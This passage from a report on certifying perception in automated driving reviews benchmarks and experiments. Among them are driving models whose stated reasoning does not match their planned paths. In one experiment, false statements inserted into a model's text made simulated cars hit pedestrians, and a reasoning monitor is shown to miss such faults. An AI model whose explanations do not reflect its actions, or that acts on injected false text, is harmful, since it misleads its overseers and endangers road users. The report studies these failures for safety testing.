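| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72 billion parameters) | 60.0% | 23.5% |

People who saw the images answered 93.3% correctly.

An ordinary test would have ranked GPT-4o and the large Qwen2-VL as equals, although only Qwen2-VL's score depended on the images. Without them, it scored 23.5%, which is below chance. This suggests that it often declined to choose an option, which is the right response when a model has no image.

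GPT-4o could do well without images because the questions named the camera and gave the object's position in the picture. A model that knows how traffic usually moves can often guess the answer from these clues. Since its totals with and without images matched, its 59% is not evidence of perception. The matching totals do not prove that GPT-4o ignored the images, however, because it may have answered different questions correctly in the two runs.

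Xie and colleagues also degraded the images in 15 ways, including fog, darkness and motion blur. People's accuracy fell considerably, while most models' accuracy barely changed. Some of the models were hardly using the images in the first place, so a tester could wrongly conclude from their steady accuracy that they see better than people in fog. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 percentage points once the question mentioned that the scene was dark. Xie and colleagues infer that models can detect a damaged image but rarely account for the damage unless prompted.

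Altering the scene is a subtler test than removing it. Gangisetty and colleagues created foggy, rainy and snowy versions of 24 clear scenes and counted how often each model changed its answer. The models did so 29.2% of the time on average, ranging from 13.4% for Moondream to 39.3% for PaliGemma. The researchers regard these rates as too low.

The figures are hard to interpret, however, because they count every change of answer, right or wrong. Many answers should stay the same. Fog, for example, does not change the colour of a traffic light. PaliGemma changed its answers most often but was much less accurate overall than LLaVA-OneVision, which changed 32.6% of its answers and got 78.3% of the original questions right. To show that a model responds correctly to weather, a tester would have to use only questions whose correct answer changes with the weather, and require the model to get both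 versions right.

### Choosing the right lane from an unknown position

A model can also choose the correct action despite misperceiving the scene. *DriveAction* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 general-purpose models on 16,185 questions about 2,610 driving scenes, collected from test users of production cars made by the Chinese company Li Auto. For each type of task, the questions cover what is visible, what it means for the car, and what the car should do. The correct actions come from what the drivers did.

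In a typical navigation scene, the driver has instructions to use the rightmost lane for an upcoming right turn. The models correctly identified their own position, such as their lane type, in only 64.5% to 71.3% of cases, but chose the correct action in 78.2% to 89.7%. A model can often choose the correct action by following the instruction or staying in its lane, without identifying which lane it is in.

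These are averages over separate sets of questions, so they do not show how often both results occurred in the same scene. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.9% on position and 89.7% on action. If every scene had included both questions, the model would have misjudged its position in about 29 scenes out of 100 and chosen a wrong action in about 10, so it would have chosen the correct action in at least about 19 of the scenes where it misjudged its position.

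A driving model that stops by default can also choose the right action at a red light without reading the light. GPT-4o mini answered 58% of questions about the traffic lights themselves correctly but chose the right action in 88% of cases. When Hao and colleagues examined individual answers from the related model GPT-4.1, they found that it generally chose to stop and wait at junctions unless it received extra information about the light.

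Habits help less when the task is to make progress, for example by changing lanes to pass a slow vehicle. *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 6,650 questions labelled by people. On tasks that required progress, all 12 were better at describing the scene than at choosing the action. The two abilities were only loosely connected. In two versions of the Qwen model, the correlations between perception scores and decision scores were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2, so how well the model perceived a scene was little help in predicting its decision.

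Correct perception still helps these models. When Hao and colleagues supplied the right answers to the earlier questions, the models chose the right action about 8 percentage points more often on average. Some of these hints almost revealed the right action, such as that the car was not in a lane that led to its destination. But the gain is evidence that accurate concepts can improve decisions when they reach the part of the system that decides.

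### Changing the reasoning and watching the path

Manalu and colleagues tested whether a VLA's stated concepts affect its driving decision by changing those concepts and measuring how far the path shifted. A rewritten decision might, for example, have the car pass a stopped truck on the left instead of the right. They tested AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-1.5 and its predecessor, Alpamayo-R1, using 799 scenes from one dataset and 349 from another. The table gives each model's average path shift in metres, and the first two columns of figures exclude the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

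| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Changing the decision moved ORION's path slightly less than changing only the wording did. By contrast, removing Alpamayo-1.5's text barely affected its path, but changing the decision moved the path by 0.64 metres on average and by about 2 metres at the end.

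The two Alpamayo models share a design, but only the newer one, Alpamayo-1.5, went through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good outputs. Alpamayo-R1's path changed when the researchers rewrote its decision, but hardly at all when they negated the decision with a fixed template or replaced it with one from another scene. Alpamayo-1.5's path changed strongly in all three cases. Training can therefore strengthen the link between text and path, though the cameras still affect the path far more.

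In their other test, the researchers erased an object that a model had named as its reason, and the model's new path did not always match its new text. They found 157 mismatches for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. In one of them, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to move right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, its text said that it would move left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same. An examiner who checked only whether the text mentioned the truck would have found the model correct both times.

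The Alpamayo models' stated directions were an equally poor guide to their paths. When AutoVLA stated a move to the left, its median endpoint was about 7 metres from the median endpoint when it stated a move to the right. For Alpamayo-1.5 the difference was 1 centimetre, although bends in the road may again explain part of the mismatch between stated direction and path.

### When the text does control the car

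*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that agreement between a model's text and its driving can be badly misleading. The team, at Uber's autonomous-vehicle laboratory, ran ORION and the two Alpamayo models in CARLA, a driving simulator. ORION's stated intention to speed up, hold its speed or slow down matched its driving 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation.

They then took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it throughout another drive. This shortened ORION's predicted path by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated on its own shortened it by 0.85 metres. ORION was reacting to patterns in the text unrelated to its meaning. Its text and its driving agreed because both responded to the same images.

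Alpamayo-1.5's text matched its driving much less often, in one situation only 13% of the time. The main reason was harmless, as the text kept calling for braking after the car had already slowed to a crawl. But the meaning of the text strongly affected the driving. On an empty road, a false statement that a car was ahead left Alpamayo-1.5 about 20 metres behind its normal position after six seconds. A regulator who ranked these models by agreement between text and driving would have preferred ORION, whose explanations were worthless.

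When a model's text controls the car, errors in the text can also affect the driving. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles in the simulated road and made Alpamayo-1.5's text state that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it always stopped for a car blocking the lane. When the model wrote its own text, the car stopped for every obstacle. The model probably relied more on text than it would on a real road, because the simulator's images differ from the real recordings on which NVIDIA trained it. The researchers therefore treat the size of these effects as an upper limit.

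If false text can cause collisions, correcting the text might prevent some. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to detect when Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning was going wrong and steer it towards better wording. An AI judge rated 75.9% of the original texts as correct and 90.0% of the steered ones. They then ran 888 simulated drives. Among the 300 hardest, the number with a collision fell from 46 (15.3%) to 32 (10.7%) with steering.

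That is the best evidence in these studies that more accurate stated concepts can make driving safer, but it is weaker than it looks. Over all 888 drives, collisions fell only from 144 to 136, which could be chance, and on the 588 easier drives they rose from 98 to 104. Karnik and colleagues defined the hard drives as those where the original model strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path. Drives selected for a bad result tend to go better when repeated, even if nothing has changed. But a simpler method that picked the best of four texts left collisions on the hard drives at 46, so selection may not explain the whole improvement.

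The benefit also depends on the model. The same method raised the accuracy of a robot arm's statements about whether it was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the arm completed no more tasks than before. Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model decides. When people evaluated a driving model's reasoning, the model did not consistently produce better paths when its reasoning was better.

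### Two weaknesses that need different tests

These models have two separate weaknesses, and each needs its own test. A model that stops at every traffic light without detecting its color behaves correctly when the light is red, but turning the light green reveals the error. A model may also produce text like ORION's, which may be correct but whose meaning does not guide the action. Changing the text while leaving the scene the same reveals this second weakness.

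Comparing the text with the driving does neither. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) examines a monitor that checks during driving whether the stated reasoning matches the path. It could catch Alpamayo-1.5 when its reasoning states a move to the left but its path goes right. It would rarely flag ORION, and it would accept a car that failed to detect a cyclist, did not mention her and drove on.

### How much this says about vehicles in service

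None of these experiments tested a vehicle that carries passengers. Gangisetty and colleagues used small models that had not been trained for driving. A robotaxi such as Waymo's also has lidar, radar and an explicit list of objects, so SmolVLM's 56% miss rate is practically no evidence of how often a robotaxi misses a hazard. *DriveAction* takes its scenes from production cars, but general-purpose models answered its questions.

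Alpamayo is closer to commercial use because NVIDIA also supplies an end-to-end driving model for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. However, the experiments used versions of Alpamayo that NVIDIA had released to the public, and the CLA runs a separate safety stack alongside its driving model. The experiments show that a capable driving model can produce text that doesn't match its path, but not how often this happens in a car on sale or how often a backup layer would correct the result.

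Manufacturers could find out whether their production models use the image, since they have the models and the data that match them. Nguyen and colleagues ask developers to repeat the tests on the kind of images they used to train their models. An authority could adapt an existing procedure. Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, testers already inject false signals from one unit and watch how the vehicle reacts, and replacing a VLA's reasoning with a false statement is much the same test.

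## What a limit on concept accuracy would have to specify

Suppose a regulator wanted to test perception directly and proposed that an ADS may miss at most 1% of cyclists. An examiner could not apply this rule until it defined a miss and specified which cyclists count, which part of the system to examine, and how many cyclists make a sufficient test.

### From one sentence to a measurement

The rule needs a list of concepts. A list of road users alone would not have covered several of the faults behind American recalls, such as the failure to recognize a closed freeway lane, but a list of everything that could matter would be endless. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the University of Waterloo and the car-parts maker DENSO, derives the list from hazards. It pairs each driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash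 in it.

When a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, missing an oncoming car or misjudging its position or speed is dangerous if the error lasts long enough that the waiting car starts to turn. Missing a distant vehicle may do no harm, in which case it would not count as an error. The definition of an error can include a distance and a duration, such as missing a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames.

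The rule must also specify where in the system to measure accuracy. In a modular car, the list of objects is a sensible choice because the planner and the backup may both rely on it, so an error there can defeat both. Motional's test car showed that the examiner also needs a second reading to establish that the planner uses the entry. A concept's meaning can depend on where it is measured. An entry in the list might be "cyclist", whereas one of the planner concepts that MIT News lists is "close to cyclist". Nobody can score the second concept without knowing how many metres count as close.

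Finally, the examiner needs a unit to count. An encounter with one cyclist is more useful than a single frame, because single frames are a poor guide to danger, as SMIRK's clustered misses showed. A car travelling at 50 km/h that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs 26 metres to stop, so the examiner could record a miss if the system had not registered a crossing cyclist by the time the car was 26 metres away.

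Recording the distance of each detection would be better still. Werling and colleagues advise against reducing it to a pass or a fail, because a late detection may still prevent a collision or make it less severe. In the example, a car whose system detected the cyclist at 20 metres would hit her at 28 km/h instead of 50.

### A good average with a dangerous miss

Even a well-defined miss rate can mislead if it averages over harmless and dangerous objects. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated junction where an automated car detects most of the objects around it but misses a vehicle coming from the left that is about to collide with it. Over 28 frames, the F1 score stays between 0.76 and 0.93, while the paper's danger-weighted object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the vehicle gets closer. An examiner who looked only at the F1 score would have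 rated the car's perception as good just before the crash.

The object score is

*S* = 1 − (16*w*₀ + 4*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + …) / (16*c*₀ + 4*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + …)

Here *c* is an object's criticality, from 0 to 1, and *w* is *c* multiplied by the severity of a possible collision. Objects the system detects presumably have a *w* of zero. The factors of 16 and 4 are meant for the two most dangerous objects, so that many harmless detections cannot make up for one serious miss.

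For a vehicle on a collision course, the criticality depends on the time to collision *t*, in seconds:

*c* = 1 / (1 + e^(3(*t* − 2.5)))

This gives 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at two and a half seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. The team also calculates similar terms for near misses and for vehicles approaching from behind, and uses the highest value.

Suppose the car misses one of the ten vehicles around it, with a criticality of 1 and a severity of 0.8, and detects the other nine, each with a criticality of 0.1. Its recall is 90% and its F1 score is 0.95, but its danger-weighted score is only 0.26.

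Gamerdinger and colleagues then combine this score with one for lane detection, using a formula in which the worse of the two dominates. They adjust the result according to whether a missed object is in the lane the system detected. They tested the method on 4,995 frames from 159 simulated accidents in the DeepAccident dataset, using statistical models of detectors instead of trained networks. The mean F1 score for objects was 0.974, but the mean object safety score was 0.697. The mean combined score was 0.552, and the lowest was 0.012.

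An earlier score from the same laboratory at the University of Tübingen appears in Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, a paper first presented at a conference in 2020. It has the form

*S* = *aD* + (1 − *a*)*T*

where *D* is the quality of detection, *T* is the quality of tracking and the user chooses the weight *a*. Detection quality is the average of two figures. One is 1 minus the number of misses and false detections per real object, and the other is the average overlap between detected and true boxes. The team lowers both *D* and *T* if detection is slow. If the system misses an object that the car could hit, they also multiply by a factor for the worst likely outcome: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death.

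In one scene from KITTI, a public dataset of recorded driving, a detector found five of nine objects and made no false detections, so its precision was 100% and its recall 55.6%. Its safety score was 0 because it missed a cyclist in the car's path. Volk and colleagues had increased the speeds in the recording so that a collision would follow.

The weighting can also change which system looks best. The table shows the results for three image-based detectors.

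| Detector | Recall, KITTI | Safety score, KITTI | Recall, virtual motorway | Safety score, virtual motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Faster-RCNN | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| RRC | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

On the motorway, RRC found the fewest objects but had the highest safety score, because it found more of the objects the car could have hit. A regulator ranking the detectors by recall would have put it last.

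### Why a weighted score makes a poor legal limit

Danger-weighted scores are more informative than plain averages, but their scales depend on many choices by their designers. The earlier paper labels a score between 0.4 and 0.6 "good" and the later one labels it "bad", although both describe it as a low probability of minor injuries. A regulator would therefore rate the mean score of 0.552 as good or bad depending on which paper's table it used.

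Some of the choices are also political. For pedestrians, Gamerdinger and colleagues calculate severity from the car's speed and the person's age. Because older people are frailer, the formulas give a severity of 0.64 for a 40-year-old and 0.74 for an 80-year-old at 50 km/h. The score therefore penalizes a system less for missing the younger person, which few legislators would want to defend in a certification rule.

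The formulas also leave gaps that a manufacturer could exploit or dispute. The later object score has no term for false detections, so a system that reported vehicles everywhere could score very well. The paper describes sorting the objects in increasing order of danger, which would give the factor of 16 to the least dangerous one, contrary to the paper's stated purpose.

In the earlier paper, RRC scores 0.79 on a virtual country road despite a recall of 14%. If every object counted, the published formula would give at most 0.57. Volk and colleagues explain that a distant object was irrelevant to safety, so they presumably left it out of the calculation. That may be reasonable, but a legal rule would have to define exactly which objects an examiner may leave out.

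Neither team tested whether a low score predicts collisions by a complete vehicle, and both state that their scores cannot guarantee the vehicle's safety. Salay and colleagues count only dangerous errors and report a separate rate for each scenario and condition, such as rain or darkness, instead of a single score. These rates are harder to compare at a glance, but each has a physical meaning and can go into an estimate of how often the car will crash.

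### Where the threshold would come from

For each hazardous scenario, Salay and colleagues multiply three quantities:

crash rate = how often the scenario occurs × how often the system misperceives it dangerously × how often that leads to a crash

The total risk from misperception is the sum of the risks from each scenario, plus an allowance for scenarios that nobody has identified. A developer can start from an acceptable total and divide it among the scenarios, or start from measured error rates and calculate the total.

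The method's inputs are uncertain. Salay and colleagues suggest an allowance for unidentified scenarios, based on NHTSA's list of typical crash situations, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. This assumes that automated vehicles crash in the same situations as human drivers. The San Francisco robotaxi dragged a pedestrian because it misjudged the point of contact, a failure that would have been hard to predict from statistics on human driving.

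Werling and colleagues give an example with illustrative numbers. In a traffic jam, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. The automated car meets this situation once every 50 hours, and one collision in ten causes severe injury. If the developer accepts one severe injury from this scenario per billion hours, the system must not fail to react in more than one of every two million encounters.

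How good each sensor has to be depends on the car's design. To meet a given safety target, a car's only sensor could miss at most one encounter in two million. If the car instead had three independent sensors and braked whenever at least two detected the obstacle, each could miss one encounter in about 2,450 and the car would still meet the target. These limits differ by a factor of about 800, so a single pass mark for both designs would be far too lenient for the first or far too strict for the second.

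The limit also depends on how the car drives. In the BMW engineers' simulation of this scenario, the injury rate was about ten times the budget for all scenarios together. The main cause was speed, because at higher speeds the sensors detected the obstacle later and the car needed more distance to stop. Faster detection would have helped, but the delay came mainly from a filter that prevented false braking. The engineers kept the filter and met the target without improving perception, by limiting how much faster the car could travel than the traffic in the next lane.

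Common causes also complicate the calculation. Rain, for example, shortens the detection distance and lengthens the braking distance, so a calculation that treats the two as independent underestimates the risk.

Nolte and colleagues stress that the gap they found between vehicle safety and component figures exists whether or not a system uses AI. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) calls the translation of general goals into detailed perception requirements "a major open issue". Developers can derive a limit for one design in one scenario if they accept the assumptions behind it, but no established method gives a regulator a single limit for all designs and scenarios.

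### How much evidence is enough

The best reason to test perception separately is statistical. For example, a perception module might miss a crossing cyclist in 1% of encounters, while a backup with its own sensor prevents a collision in 99% of those misses.

| | Expected number in 1,000 encounters | Chance of seeing at least one | Encounters needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
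| Misses | 10 | more than 99.9% | 299 |
| Collisions | 0.1 | 9.5% | about 30,000 |

Over 1,000 encounters, a test that counts misses would almost certainly find the fault, but one that counts collisions probably would not. This difference disappears if the backup uses the same object list as the planner, because collisions could then be as frequent as misses.

Ten misses, however, are too few to show how reliable the backup is, just as ten successful runs are too few to prove much in the range test of Regulation No. 157. The examiner would have to test the backup separately, for instance by deleting cyclists from the planner's input. If the backup handled 299 such deletions without a failure, the examiner could be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time.

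Stricter limits need far more data. A system with a miss rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of getting through *n* independent encounters without a miss. To rule out a rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, which requires about 3/*p* encounters without a miss.

| Miss rate to rule out | Encounters needed with no miss | Encounters needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
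| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |

If each car met one crossing cyclist an hour and drove ten hours a day, ten test cars would need more than eight years to collect 300,000 encounters. A fleet of 4,488 cars, the size of Waymo's in November 2026, would need about a week. So a company with a large fleet on the road can gather this evidence, but a newcomer cannot gather it by driving before approval.

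A test that allows no misses also rejects good systems. A system with half the permitted miss rate has only a 22% chance of passing. To have a 95% chance, it would need a miss rate almost 60 times lower than the limit.

The rule must also specify the statistical method. BMW's engineers used a formula that gave an estimated miss rate of 1 in 1,002 for a sensor with no recorded misses. After 100,000 encounters without a miss, the same formula would give about 1 in 100,000. But a system with exactly that miss rate would have a 37% chance of recording no misses in 100,000 encounters, so the estimate falls well short of 95% confidence. Salay and colleagues add a safety margin to the observed rate, but their formula gives a margin of zero if the test contains no misses, so a test of only 31 frames could produce an estimated miss rate of zero.

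The limit should measure sample size in encounters rather than video frames, because successive frames show nearly the same scene. At ten frames per second, a camera produces 300,000 frames in little more than eight hours. If an encounter lasts 50 frames and the errors in any two of them have a correlation of 0.5, those 50 frames contain about as much information as two independent ones.

How strongly errors are correlated across frames depends on their cause. Salay and colleagues give the example of a car that misjudges an oncoming vehicle's position. Raindrops may disturb each frame separately, whereas a highly reflective surface can cause the same error in every frame. If a system misses a cyclist in 1% of frames and the errors are independent, it will almost never miss her in ten frames in a row. If the errors always persist throughout an encounter, it will miss her in all ten frames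 in 1% of encounters.

Simulation could supply the missing encounters if its sensor data were realistic enough. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of this problem. Tests give false confidence if the simulator is too easy and raise false alarms if it has unrealistic defects. Only 61 of the studies reported measurements from more than one of four areas: sensing and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even these do not establish which differences from reality change whether a system passes a test. An authority should therefore not treat 300,000 simulated cyclists as equivalent to the same number of real ones.

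### Objections to a perception test

One objection is that manufacturers would tune their systems to the test. To limit this, Werling and colleagues recommend keeping validation data separate and restricting developers' access to it. An authority could keep its recordings secret and replace them regularly. Behavioural tests have the same weakness, because developers can tune their systems to known scenarios.

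A manufacturer could also lower its miss rate on a perception test by adding uncertain detections of cyclists to the list of objects, while the planner ignored every entry with low confidence. To prevent this, the examiner would have to apply the planner's own confidence threshold and limit false detections as well as misses.

Manufacturers could also dispute the labels. If labellers mark a cyclist who is not there in one encounter out of 1,000, they will produce 300 false "misses" in 300,000 encounters, while a system at the limit of 1 in 100,000 would have only three real misses. A second team could recheck the disagreements between the labellers and the system at modest cost, but it would not find cyclists whom both had overlooked. Testing on a track avoids this problem because the examiner knows where the dummy is, but it covers only a few kinds of target.

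An authority would need to publish its scoring software as well as its definitions, because people can also dispute how a score was calculated. Gamerdinger and colleagues report a mean precision of 0.996 and a mean recall of 0.950. Their formula gives a detection accuracy of about 0.95 from these figures, but they report 0.457. They attribute the low value to imperfect overlap between boxes, which the formula does not include.

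Software is updated often, so a regulator would have to specify how long a result remains valid. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that changing the software can require new evidence. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026), a study of industrial practice, reports that inconsistent performance thresholds and unclear policies for handling regressions force developers to recalibrate later. A regulator would also have to specify, for example, whether an updated system may detect more cyclists overall but fewer at night.

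Perception tests have an advantage here because an examiner can replay stored sensor data through each new version and compare the results. A new planner may take a different path, which would change what the sensors recorded. In the approach of Salay and colleagues, retraining a component directly affects only the measured error rates, so the list of hazards and the structure of the argument stay the same. But reusing the same recordings makes it easier to tune a system to them, so some of the data would have to be new each time.

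Technology neutrality is harder to preserve, because a limit on the accuracy of entries in an object list favours designs that have such a list. This is why Nolte and colleagues prefer technology-neutral analysis and why Japan asked about end-to-end systems. An authority could reduce the bias by defining detection by its effect on the planned path. An examiner would choose scenes in which a cyclist should affect the path, remove the cyclist from the sensor data, and check whether the path changed. This test works with or without an object list, but it measures whether the cyclist influences the plan, not whether the system has identified her as a cyclist.

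Shin (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, which is that safety depends on how components interact, so a reliable component can still be part of an unsafe system. In his example, glare causes a perception module to misclassify a pedestrian as a shadow, and the planner has a rule to drive through shadows. More training will never eliminate such errors, so the planner should respond cautiously when the module's confidence is low. This is a reason not to rely on perception accuracy alone. But the planner's caution depends on the module's confidence being trustworthy, and checking that requires comparing its output with the true scene.

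### Five ways to use perception evidence

Some experts would leave perception out of certification and test how the vehicle drives instead. Fortune (2024) reports that researcher Henry Liu favours a basic competency test, which he expects companies to pass easily if they are ready for large-scale deployment. NHTSA's planned rule on behavioural competencies suggests a similar approach. A regulator that wants evidence about perception has at least five options, which it can combine.

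| Option | Who sets the limit | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Use with end-to-end models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pass mark | Regulator | Systems below a shared minimum | One figure does not suit every design | Difficult without a readable concept |
| Declared value, checked by test | Manufacturer | Greatly exaggerated claims | Small samples cannot confirm rare misses | Possible if a change of path counts as detection |
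| Audited evidence in a safety case | Manufacturer, subject to the authority's judgement | How misses relate to collisions | Depends on the assessor | Possible, but the evidence may be purely behavioural |
| Tests with backups switched off | No perception limit needed | Which layer prevents a collision | Does not measure rare misses | Possible if the backup is separate |
| Recording of perceived objects in service | No limit needed at first | Late detections in real traffic | Evidence comes after deployment | Requires a readable output |

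A **common pass mark** is the easiest option to explain and enforce. It suits quantities with a direct physical basis, such as the 46-metre detection range in UN Regulation No. 157. For a single sensor's miss rate, the BMW example suggests that a fair pass mark could vary by a factor of hundreds between designs. Even the Tübingen researchers, who built their scores to compare perception systems, do not propose a legal minimum.

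With **declared values**, each manufacturer could choose a figure that suits its design. Suppose one declares that its system misses one crossing cyclist in 1,000, and the authority rejects the claim if it sees two or more misses in 100 test runs. The authority has a 96% chance of rejecting the claim if the true rate is one in 20, but only a 9% chance if it is one in 200, which is still five times the declared rate. A manufacturer whose declared rate is correct would fail less than 1% of the time. This test would deter gross exaggeration, but the manufacturer would still have to justify the declared value with much more data.

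That justification belongs in the safety case, where the authority can ask how the miss rate relates to collisions. BMW's engineers take a similar approach. The self-driving company Aurora goes further and argues for publishing safety claims with detailed evidence for each, according to Axios' *Aurora offers an open book test for self-driving cars* (2021). Publication would let outsiders check assumptions such as the independence of the sensors. The EU and UN rules do not require publication.

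Switching off the backups, on a track or in simulation, shows whether the planner responds to a cyclist by itself. Shin instead proposes inserting faults into the messages between modules, such as hiding an obstacle from the planner for one second, and checking whether a set of test scenarios exposes them. If a fault changes the steering or braking but causes no safety violation, the scenarios are too weak. If it never changes anything, Shin provisionally treats the system as safe by design against that fault.

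An examiner should be careful with the last step. Hiding the cyclist from the planner in Motional's car would have changed nothing, because the planner had no input for cyclists. The lack of a reaction would have been a sign of that fault, not of safe design. Shin's paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments, so it is unknown how many real faults this method would find.

**Recording perceived objects in service** would provide samples too large to collect in tests before approval. The EU's current list of events to record does not include perceived objects. A car that first detects a cyclist at 15 metres could later calculate her earlier path and whether its sensors should have detected her at 40 metres. The manufacturer could then report how often the car detects objects late, including when it does not brake hard.

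*Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes a recommendation to attach indicators to the claims in a safety case, so developers can see whether the assumptions hold. The rate of late detections would be a natural indicator for a claim about cyclists.

If the system never registers a cyclist, such a record would have no entry for her. To find such misses, the manufacturer would have to keep some raw sensor data and have people or a separate program examine it. *Connected Dependability Cage* proposes two monitors that check the perception system during driving, one for its functions and one for anomalies, and their alarms could help select which recordings to examine. But a monitor can miss the same cyclist as the system it checks, so the manufacturer would also have to select some recordings at random.
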